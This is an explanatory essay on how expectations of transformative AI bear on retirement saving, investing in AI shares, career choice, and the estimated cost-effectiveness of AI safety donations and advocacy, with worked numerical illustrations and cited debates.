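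He also points out that saving is easier to reverse than it looks. Emptying a US retirement account early costs 10% of the money plus the tax due. A commenter on *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, adds that some US accounts allow tax-free withdrawals after five years in certain circumstances and give some protection in bankruptcy. Some other countries make early withdrawal much harder, so this argument depends on where someone lives.

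A commenter on *rational retirement plans*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complains that Mowshowitz doesn't explain in which futures people would need savings or how likely those futures are. One partial answer is a rule of thumb from the Effective Altruism Forum that people should estimate the chance that AI will *not* have transformed the economy by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who normally saves $500 a month and puts the chance at 40% would save $200.

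The rule is easy to use, but it treats savings as worthless in every future that AI transforms. Its author makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs soon, and that exception could matter more than the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the 60% chance of transformation consists of:

- a 10% chance of extinction, in which savings are useless;
- a 30% chance of wealth that everyone shares, in which they are unnecessary;
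- a 20% chance of lost wages with little public support, in which the person needs one and a half times their normal savings.

The adjusted percentage is 40% + 1.5 × 20% = 70%, or $350 a month. If the last future is 40% likely and shared wealth only 10%, the percentage rises to 100%, though the overall chance of transformation is unchanged. Levin and his commenters therefore disagree mainly about who will own the wealth AI creates, and much less about when AGI will arrive.

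### Why nobody can collect on a bet on extinction

Sceptics such as the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged people who expect a catastrophe to bet money on it, but nobody could collect on a bet that pays out after extinction. An investor could *short* the stock market, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The investor benefits only if prices fall while markets still function and there is time to spend the profit. If AI keeps making companies more valuable until the disaster, the investor will only lose money.

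The pessimist therefore has to get the money first. Caplan has a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction very likely. Yudkowsky received $100 and must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity survives. That is a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. If he values spending equally at both dates, the bet is worthwhile for him when he thinks survival is less than 50% likely. But he benefits only if he spends the $100 and accepts being $200 poorer if humanity survives. If he sets money aside for the repayment, he gains very little.

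Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to debt in general and advises against large loans other than a mortgage. Even someone who is almost sure of doom by 2050 would probably be alive when many of their loans came due.

Ordinary financial behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) summarise a Business Insider report on six AI safety experts, who aren't a representative sample.

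| Expert | Estimated risk | Retirement plans |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Contributes the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans mostly as normal |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% for extinction within ten years | Has stopped contributing |
| David Krueger | Over 50% for extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on them |
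| Adam Gleave | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions | Hasn't changed them |

Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.9% risk over a century works out to about 50% per decade, or 6.7% a year, if the risk is constant. Soares's estimate implies at least the same yearly rate, if his risk is also constant. Yet Yampolskiy saves as much as he can, while Soares hasn't paid into his 401(k), a US workplace pension, for a decade. Yampolskiy explains that he would rather not be poor in the 0.1% of futures where people survive. His case for saving is stronger than that, because at a constant rate he has about a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years.

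Soares, who has stopped saving for retirement, doesn't think extinction is inevitable either and says he does everything he can to stop it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

### AI shares as a hedge

Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, saves more because he fears that AI will leave him unable to earn a living. About half his portfolio is in broad global index funds. He also owns a semiconductor fund and shares in the cloud-computing companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix.

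He is using AI shares as a *hedge*, an investment that gains value when something else he depends on loses value. If AI matters less than he expects, his shares will fall, but he'll have many years of wages to make up the loss. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that someone who earns $60,000 a year puts $50,000 into AI shares. If they lose their job to AI and the shares quadruple, they have the equivalent of more than three years' pay. If AI matters less than expected and the shares fall by 80%, they lose the equivalent of eight months' pay but still have a job.

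| Future | Wages | AI shares | Does the hedge work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers and these companies profit | Fall | Rise | Yes |
| AI disappoints | Continue | Fall | It loses money, but the person can keep earning |
| AI replaces workers but others take the profits | Fall | Fall | No, and the person needs it most |
| Survivable catastrophe that closes markets | Fall or stop | Unavailable or worthless | No |
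| Extinction | None | Worthless | No |

The scenario in the second row is a serious possibility. The Straits Times' *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* describes a future in which data centres don't pay off and the market falls and doesn't recover for years. A 30-year-old could wait for the recovery, but a 62-year-old might have to sell while prices are low. The hedge is also poor for employees of AI companies, who could lose their jobs at the same time as their shares lose their value. The third row is a reason to choose broad funds over a few chosen companies, because even someone who is right about AI can easily pick the wrong ones.

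The moral objection is that buying these shares may help fund the development of dangerous AI. Mowshowitz advises against investing in any AI company that could be short of funding. He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which he thought had so much cash that their share prices barely affected what they could spend. The exception holds only if that assumption is right, and it wouldn't cover a young company that relies on outside money to build data centres. Yampolskiy avoids direct investments in AI labs altogether.

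Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, left before any of his shares there had vested, but he still owns OpenAI shares. He called them "blood money" in a public conversation at Stanford, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He admitted he likes the money and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. His interviewer suggested that keeping the shares weakens his credibility, which matters even if the shares have no effect on OpenAI.

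The usual defence is that one small investor makes almost no difference. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. The company benefits only if the purchase raises the share price, which lowers its *cost of capital* (the return it must offer investors).

The effect on the company is tiny. Suppose a $10,000 purchase permanently adds $10,000 to the market value of a $1 trillion company, an increase of one part in 100 million. If the company later sells $50 billion of new shares, it raises an extra $500. If the purchase has five times that effect on the price, the company raises an extra $2,500. If other investors sell until the price returns to where it was, the company raises nothing extra.

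Even so, $500 is 5% of the original purchase, which isn't obviously negligible. A small donation to safety research is also tiny compared with the whole field, but donors don't usually conclude that it does nothing. It makes more sense to compare the effect per dollar, which depends on how much purchases move prices and how much new money the company raises. Mowshowitz argues from how companies get funding but doesn't measure the effect, and Coxon gives no evidence for his view.

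New shares are different because the buyer's money goes to the company. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were tentatively planning to go public as early as the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. If demand for the shares exceeds supply, someone else would probably replace a small investor who stayed out, and the company would raise almost the same amount. If demand is weak, that investor's money matters more. A worried person who wants the hedge can avoid most of the problem by skipping new share sales and owning AI companies only through a broad fund.

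### Plans that survive a change of forecast

Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for the early arrival of AGI, originally expected it by the end of 2027. He defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 he moved his median forecast to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. In November he returned it to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on AI research at Anthropic.

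Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But someone who spends $40,000 a year and had planned for their savings to run out at the end of 2027 would have discovered in February that they were $80,000 short. Nine months later the plan would have looked fine again, though they had done nothing to fix it.

Other forecasts have moved too, and not always in the same direction. In 2020, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the median date for AGI 50 years away. By February 2026 their median was 2033, compared with 2031 a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Over three months at around the same time, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

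Someone whose median forecast for AGI is the end of 2027 still thinks there's a 50% chance that it will come later, and people wouldn't necessarily lose their jobs or die when it arrives. Jurkovic turned down a bet on when superintelligence would arrive, partly because he wasn't sure that money or agreements would mean anything afterwards.

Some financial decisions cost little if they turn out to be wrong. Skipping one year's $5,000 pension contribution leaves a person with about $16,000 less in the pension at retirement, assuming 4% annual growth for 30 years, but they still have the $5,000 and can start contributing again the next year. Emptying the account or taking on debts they can't repay is much harder to undo.

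Deciding whether to have children is harder still, and the advice conflicts. Krueger has decided not to have any, while Mowshowitz thinks nearly everyone who wants them should go ahead. Levin tells people not to rush, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as it is in one's thirties today. That advice is risky for anyone who definitely wants children, because if the medicine arrives ten years late, a woman who waited for it may no longer be able to conceive.

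Jurkovic recommends skipping intermediate steps, so a person who plans to spend a year gaining credentials before applying to an AI company should consider applying now. This is good advice even if his AI timeline is wrong, because applying takes little effort and the applicant can keep their current job or university place until they get an offer. Leaving before then would be much riskier. Mowshowitz thinks people should take AI into account when they choose a new career, but shouldn't abandon a job yet because nobody knows which work will disappear or when.

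Coxon now says he isn't sure he was right to leave Anthropic, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He hasn't ruled out returning to an AI lab. Someone considering a similar move could first ask for unpaid leave, or check whether their employer would take them back.

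## Estimating the effect of one donation or one career

A donor or safety researcher has to estimate how much they change a risk that 8 billion people share, while a household can estimate what a respirator or a pension is worth from its own risks. The usual unit for changes in the shared risk is the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe, which the examples here treat as extinction. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive.

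### From the total risk to one person's effect

One way to make the estimate is to multiply four numbers:

effect = P × s × m × c

- P is the probability of extinction from AI;
- s is the share of that probability that more safety work could remove;
- m is the fraction of the removable risk that one more career or donation removes;
- c is the chance that the work wouldn't have happened anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an AI catastrophe, P, is 5% and that more work could remove a fifth of it. That fifth is one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe). If one career removes a ten-thousandth of this, and there's a 30% chance that nobody else would have done the work, the career averts 0.3 microdooms, or 2,400 expected deaths. If P is 0.5% and the other assumptions stay the same, it averts 0.03 microdooms.

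Nobody can measure m because there is only one world to observe, so people assume a curve. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. If an ideal workforce of N people would remove an amount of risk A in total, then n people remove A × ln(n) / ln(N), and one more person removes about A / (n × ln(N)).

One published version of this model has 350 current workers, an ideal workforce of 100,000 and 20 percentage points of removable risk. The formula gives 0.20 / (350 × 11.5), or just under 50 microdooms for one more career (the published figure is 49). That would be almost 400,000 expected lives saved if c is 1, meaning nobody else would have filled the role.

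### How many people already do this work

The figure of 350 workers is out of date. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time staff work on technical safety research and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. With 1,100 workers, the formula gives about 16 microdooms for one more career. The technical workforce has been growing by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%. If those rates held for another year, the total would reach roughly 1,380 and the result would fall to 13.

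The count is rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told McAleese that the centre has about 18 technical safety staff, rather than the 10 on the list. The researcher also pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. But someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 staff listed for that centre do relevant work.

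The numbers for AI companies are even less certain. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in the March article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 people focused on making AI safe among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese lists about 105 at the first three and none at xAI. Much of the gap comes from OpenAI, where Olson counts around 200 people and McAleese 25. Mentat objects that Olson doesn't define safety work. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's would bring the total workforce to about 1,370, which again gives 13 microdooms. If the true workforce is 3,000, the estimate falls to 6 microdooms.

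The size of the ideal workforce matters much less. Raising it from 10,000 to a million lowers the result only from 20 microdooms to 13, because the formula uses the logarithm of the workforce size.

A bigger problem is the assumption that 100,000 workers would remove 20 percentage points of risk. On this curve, the first 1,100 workers have already removed about 12 points, and expanding to 100,000 would remove another 8. Someone who puts the remaining risk at 3%, the median for domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, can't use these inputs, because 8 points is more than all the risk that remains. If the expansion would instead remove a third of a 3% risk (an illustrative share), one more career averts about 2 microdooms. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it averts about 0.26.

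### When a few people do most of the good

The logarithmic model treats all workers as equally useful. An alternative uses a *Pareto distribution*, in which a small minority accounts for most of the total. In one version, 10% of safety workers have 90% of the impact, and 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points.

| Position among safety workers | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
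| Median | 31 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is higher than the 90th percentile because a few people at the top raise it. Someone with no idea where they would rank should use the mean as their expected value, but they will probably achieve much less. A trial project of a few months would be worth doing to find out where they rank, since a person at the 80th percentile achieves more than three times as much as one at the median.

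We can only guess how unequal the real distribution is. A 1989 study of Norwegian universities found that about 20% of tenured staff produced half the publications, which is much less extreme than 10% producing 90%. But publication counts are a poor measure of whether research prevents a disaster, and a single important result could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary papers.

The Pareto figures are also averages for people already in the field, but a newcomer needs to know what one more person would add. The Pareto mean is 286 microdooms, which is 10 percentage points divided among 350 people. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 workers also reduce the risk by about 10 points, but the next person adds only 50 microdooms because earlier workers have already made the easiest gains. If returns diminish this way, the Pareto mean is nearly six times too high for a newcomer. If the same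 total reduction is divided among 1,100 workers, the Pareto mean falls to 91 microdooms and the median to about 10, even before any correction for diminishing returns.

A third approach assumes that growing the field from 350 workers to 10,000 would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with each added worker contributing equally. Each additional career then averts about 10 microdooms. This is close to the updated logarithmic result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the 10-point reduction is an assumption.

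### Whether someone else would have done it

If an employer would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, a new employee adds only the remaining 10% to that job. They also free the other candidate to do something else, which may be useful too. So c has to account for both effects, not just the chance that the position would have stayed empty.

How much one person adds by taking a safety job probably depends heavily on the role. A review of safety hiring in April 2026 found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish such programmes this year. That is about twice McAleese's count of the whole safety workforce. A new graduate who gets a fellowship may well displace someone almost as good. Security specialists, senior operations staff and experienced researchers who can supervise others are much harder to find. Some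 generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10% for the graduate and 60% for an experienced research manager. Multiplying 16 microdooms by c gives 1.6 averted by the graduate and 9.6 by the manager. This probably understates the difference, because a good manager can make several junior researchers more productive.

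If a large foundation would have covered a project's budget anyway, a $10,000 donation leaves the foundation with $10,000 more to spend elsewhere. The donation's effect is whatever the foundation does with that money. If its next choice does 60% as much good, the donor achieves 60% of what they expected. If the foundation would leave the money unspent for years, the donor may achieve very little.

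The 2026 evidence on whether small donors still fill gaps is indirect. The hiring review found that only a few dozen people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, too few for the field's needs. Good projects could therefore go unfunded even when money is available, because nobody at a foundation has time to assess them. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older analysis, reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, a specialist grantmaker, spent only around an hour on each grant.

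This argument favours small donors who know a project or its staff well enough to judge something a busy grantmaker would miss. It's much weaker for a donor with no special knowledge, who has the same difficulty as the foundations and less experience. Projects don't always lack money, and the review found that some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. None of this shows how often a small donation pays for work that wouldn't otherwise happen, so it makes sense for donors to ask a project what it would do without their money.

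### What a microdoom costs

Published costs per microdoom differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they measure different things. Some are estimates of what safety work achieves per dollar, while others are *bars*, the most that a funder should be willing to pay. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* illustrates the difference with headphones. Good headphones might be worth at least $6,000 to someone who works better with them, but there's no reason to pay that much when an excellent pair costs less than $500. Similarly, even if averting a microdoom is worth $200 million, a donor shouldn't pay that much when another project can do it for $1 million.

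| Figure | Cost per microdoom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious bar in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | $54,000 | Existing funders spend everything they have and remove the whole risk |
| Technical safety work in the same analysis | $267,000 (median) | The field's past cost divided by its assumed effect |
| A 2026 comparison of lives saved by donors | $1.2 million | Estimates that language models drafted and revised |
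| Median of published bars | $4.6 million | Other people's judgements |
| Upper bar in *Thresholds* | About $30 million | The most humanity could plausibly mobilise |
| Open Philanthropy, a large foundation | $200 million | A price at which prevention would still beat global health work |

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) collected published cost-effectiveness bars and found a median reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. At that rate, a microdoom (a one-in-a-million reduction in risk) costs about $4.6 million. Grilo notes that the bars cover existential risk in general and that, as far as he knows, people always guess these reductions directly. The median of these guesses helps show what funders think, but it isn't evidence that anyone can buy a microdoom at that price.

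The $1.2 million figure looks more like an actual price. A researcher from ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters, said it agreed well with a median of $2.5 million from earlier academic work on AI safety spending. But the earlier figure was for spending beyond the first $3 billion, and he now expects the field to spend far more than that, which should lower the return on an extra dollar. Such estimates can also be rough. The language models applied an overall adjustment that tripled the estimated cost of averting a microdoom through resilient food work, while the ALLFED researcher thought the adjustment should have lowered it.

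The technical safety estimate is easier to check because its inputs are simple. It assumes that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, with 300 to 10,000 people each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. With values chosen from those ranges, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1 billion. If they lowered the risk by half a percentage point, that is $200,000 per microdoom.

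This is again an average over everything the field has done. On the logarithmic curve, the 2,001st worker achieves about an eighth as much as the average of the first 2,000, so averting the next microdoom would cost about $1.5 million. This correction explains most of the gap between the lower technical estimate and the $1.2 million one, but it depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

The estimated cost of technical work depends heavily on which average is used. The median is $267,000 per microdoom, but the mean is about $940 million, because dividing by an effect close to zero gives a very large cost. Averaging the effect per dollar instead gives 13.6 microdooms per million dollars, or about $74,000 each. This last average is the right one for someone who wants the highest expected effect, but it depends on the most optimistic inputs.

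At $1.2 million per microdoom, a $10,000 donation lowers the probability of extinction by about 8 in a billion. At $4.6 million it's about 2 in a billion, and at $267,000 it's 37 in a billion.

Mistakes are also easy to miss when the units are unfamiliar. *Thresholds* describes an illustration from the research group Rethink Priorities in which $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. The paper converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). If the 0.6% means percentage points, the correct figure is $133–333 million, about 80 times as high.

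### A career calculator with the wrong inputs

In April 2026 a first-year university student published a calculator for the value of becoming a safety researcher. The default inputs were meant to be cautious:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe;
- a career of 3.6 years, ending when artificial general intelligence arrives in about 2033;
- a 5% fall in the risk for each doubling of all the safety research ever done;
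- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job;
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations.

By this estimate, an average graduate would do as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends. GiveWell evaluates charities, mostly in global health, and its top choices save a life for a few thousand dollars.

In May a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that had assessed the risk of staying in London, found two errors in the student's post. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. The post also attributed the 2033 date to a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that didn't exist, and the group's real forecast was three years older. The student had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find sources and couldn't explain where the 0.75% came from. According to an added note, other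 numbers were probably wrong too, and the post was endorsed only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Correcting the probability raises the result about 33-fold, if everything else stays the same. The Samotsvety member therefore thought that the argument still held and that the original figures could serve as a conservative estimate. That's fair for the probability, but an error in a cautious direction there doesn't make the other inputs reliable. The student admitted that nobody had measured the 5% and that the 30% was a judgement call.

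The evidence for the 30% doesn't support it well. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, grew 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold. The student took this as a sign that not everyone is replaceable, but it could equally mean that each person who gets a job has more substitutes.

The $5.1 million corresponds to a small estimated effect on risk. Over the whole career, it represents about 3,400 expected lives, or just 0.04 microdooms with 90 billion people at stake. The updated logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms, about 400 times as many. If only people now alive count, the calculator's result falls to about 300 lives. So more than 90% of the career's value comes from counting future generations equally, an ethical choice that better data about AI safety could not settle.

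### Why the best-looking option is probably overestimated

Suppose ten projects would each avert one microdoom per million dollars. A donor's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The project that looks best will, on average, appear to avert about 1.8 microdooms per million dollars. With a hundred projects, that figure rises to about 2.3. A donor who picks the best-looking project will therefore usually overestimate its effect, even if nobody exaggerated.

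Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value has been overestimated, a problem called the *optimizer's curse*. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that it also affects people who compare charities informally, since they too choose the option that seems best based on uncertain impressions. The curse is worse when the errors are larger. On the ranges in *Thresholds*, technical safety work could cost anywhere from $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom, so an estimate of its cost-effectiveness could be far too high.

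In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed correcting an estimate by starting with a *prior*, which is what someone believed before seeing the estimate, and moving further towards the estimate the more reliable it is. Similarly, most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5.

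BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, used a formula that does much the same. It gave each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Three perfect reviews would then produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would produce 4.70.

If an estimate has a normally distributed error, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a calculation gives an estimate of 10.

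| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

If the error is always as large as the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). When X is above 1, a larger estimate therefore gives a smaller adjusted value. GiveWell uses this result against arguments that a project must be worth funding because the stakes are enormous.

This caution also had a practical basis. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. Safety work is harder to evaluate than aid because aid programmes can run trials and count results, while a safety researcher may never find out whether their work prevented anything.

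### Why the adjustment may not be enough to reject safety work

Kaas (2013) argues in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that Karnofsky's examples give such a low answer because the prior practically rules out high returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that stood to gain from this conclusion, funded the work, but readers can check the argument without trusting its funder.

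Kaas gives the example of a charity that hopes to invent "metawidgets". Its work has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so the expected value is 0.51. An analysis then reports a value of 100. Half the time the analysis finds the true value, and otherwise it picks one of the three values at random, so it is four times as likely to report 100 when that is the true value as when it isn't. The report raises the expected value to only 0.54.

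If the prior chance of the highest value is 1% instead of 0.01%, with the difference taken from the chance that the work is worthless, the same report brings the expected value to about 4.4. So the adjustment can make a high estimate almost irrelevant or leave much of it intact, depending on whether the donor initially put the chance of success at 0.01% or 1%.

Under Karnofsky's normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average itself. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, replied that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A donor with a normal prior would have wrongly considered such a large difference practically impossible.

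A *log-normal* distribution, in which errors multiply instead of adding, suits microdooms better. Suppose someone's prior median for a safety career is 0.1 microdooms, the logarithmic model gives 16, and both are uncertain by a factor of ten (one standard deviation). The adjusted median is 1.3 microdooms, but the mean is 4.8 because there's some chance of a very large effect. If the model is instead uncertain by a factor of 100, the median falls to 0.3 and the mean to 2.3. With these illustrative inputs, someone can be very sceptical of the 16 and still estimate an expected effect well above their original median.

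Kaas also warns against discounting an estimate twice. If the person who made the estimate already reduced it because most projects fail, a donor who reduces it again for the same reason will get an answer that is too low.

The reply was stronger in 2013 than it is now. Kaas used an estimate that AI risk research saved about eight expected lives per dollar, when aid charities saved one for roughly $1,000. On those figures, AI safety was the better choice even if the estimate had only a one-in-8,000 chance of being right and the work would otherwise achieve nothing. At $1.2 million per microdoom, saving one of the people now alive costs an expected $150, compared with about $5,000 through GiveWell's top charities. On the same assumption, AI safety is then the better choice only if the estimate has at least a 3% chance of being right, or about 12% at $4.6 million per microdoom. Those thresholds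 are still low, but a reasonable sceptic could think that safety work doesn't meet them. Counting future generations would lower both.

In a comment on Kaas's post, Karnofsky agreed that the adjustment doesn't defeat existential risk charity in general. He thought it defeats a charity that has no strong argument for its own effectiveness and relies only on the size of the stakes. That leaves the two of them closer than their titles suggest, and it gives donors something practical to do: ask what a project has produced and who has used it. (Whether to act on tiny probabilities even when the estimates are sound is a separate question.)

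### Safety work that makes things worse

In all these models, safety work helps or, at worst, does nothing, but some people in the field think much of it has done harm. One critic of the 2026 calculator believes past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably can prevent some accidents, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell. The same critic suspects that research on current models draws people away from the problems of much more capable ones. A second critic argued that useless or exaggerated research also does harm, because it wastes attention and encourages false confidence.

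*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* raises the broader worry that efforts to reduce AI risk may have increased it. People from the rationality community, a network of writers and researchers who worried about AI early on, were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings that AI would be powerful may also have attracted investors who cared only about the power. Karnofsky once argued that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might be making things worse, because he considered its approach to building safe AI unnecessarily dangerous.

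These claims are plausible, but nobody has measured how much later AI would have arrived without safety research. Other companies might have developed the same methods within months because customers wanted useful products. The early warnings may also have done harm, but another warning today might add almost nothing to it because people already know that AI is powerful. A donor only needs to know the effect of new work, so the field's history matters mainly where the same mechanism still operates.

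*Sign uncertainty*, not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance, is easy to add to the calculation. If a project has a probability q of doing harm, and the harm would be as large as the benefit, its expected effect is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The 10% chance of harm suggested for the calculator would therefore remove a fifth of the value. Rethink Priorities has used default settings that give a small AI safety project a 3.6% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 30% chance that the effect is bad. If good and bad effects are equally large, that 30% chance removes 60% of the value the project would have if every effect were good.

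A project's possible harm and benefit can differ in size. If speeding up AI would do three times as much harm as a successful project does good, the project is worth funding only when the chance of harm is below 25%. This risk matters most for work that companies can immediately turn into better products. It matters less for work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, although developers can also learn from the tests what to improve.

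The critic who thought past research had sped up AI advised people not to start a safety career until they could explain how earlier work did harm and how theirs would avoid it. That may be too strict for someone considering a three-month fellowship, where they could learn this, but it's good advice for choosing a project. If a project will either help or do an equal amount of harm, lowering the chance of harm from 30% to 10% doubles its expected effect, as much as doing twice the work would.

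## What is known about whether advocacy works

Advocacy, such as a letter or a march, lowers the risk only if it changes what lawmakers or companies do, the change lasts, and the new law or policy makes a catastrophe less likely. Researchers have run good experiments on how lawmakers and voters respond to pressure, but mostly on subjects far from AI. Estimates of how much any particular law would lower the risk are still guesswork.

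### Contacting a lawmaker

A lawmaker who hears from voters before a vote may change sides to please them. Researchers have tested this on real votes in two US state legislatures. In New Hampshire, volunteers sent randomly chosen legislators about three emails each in support of a bill. This raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points compared with legislators who received none, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on messaging campaigns. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may matter more there than in a larger district.

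*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether calls from constituents affected Michigan legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill. Callers for a health non-profit rang constituents, read them a script about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Being assigned any calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group than in the other two, which could easily be chance but is weak evidence that calls beyond the first twenty or so add little.

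These effects are large, but each experiment covered a single bill. Bergan (2015), who also ran the New Hampshire experiment, says that relatively little is known about advocacy campaigns.

*Writing Your Representatives* reduces the two results to be cautious, then uses them to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. The median estimate is 17,000 for Michigan, with a 90% range of 6,200 to 130,000. For the US Congress, it's 2.2 million, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million, because members represent far more people and probably get more messages per constituent.

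A simple calculation with illustrative inputs gives a similar figure for Michigan. Suppose a message makes one member of a 110-seat chamber half a percentage point more likely to vote yes. That adds 0.005 expected votes, or 0.0045% of the chamber. If shifting 1% of the votes would reverse the result on 1.3% of bills, each message has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the outcome. Because the 1.3% is an average over all bills, the chance is far higher for a bill heading for a close vote and almost zero for one that will pass easily.

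### Whether the experiments carry over to AI

Some supporters lobbied for the Michigan bill and at least one conservative Christian group opposed it, but there was little other campaigning, so twenty calls may have been most of what a legislator heard about it. AI is now a much more prominent issue. In exit polling from the November 2026 elections, 56% of US voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

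That matters because legislators may respond differently to prominent issues. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* describes a survey of state legislators in which the number of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that email has made messages so easy to send that a large number no longer shows how much people care, and legislators rely instead on whether they trust the sender. The experiments deserve more weight because they measured real votes. But they compared some messages with none, so both findings could be true if the first few messages have a large effect and later ones have almost none. In that case, another letter about AI would have less effect than the experiments suggest.

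The volume is also much higher in Congress. Members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may now get about 3,000. Even so, 88% of congressional staff in one survey said personalised emails influence the lawmaker they work for, according to Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*. Staff have a reason to say this whether or not it's true. Their ranking of methods may be more reliable. They rank in-person visits above personal messages, followed by lobbyists and then form letters.

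Both experiments also concerned a particular bill. But ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, offers a form letter that expresses general concern. A lawmaker can agree with such a letter and do nothing. The letter might make them more receptive to a later bill, but neither experiment measured that.

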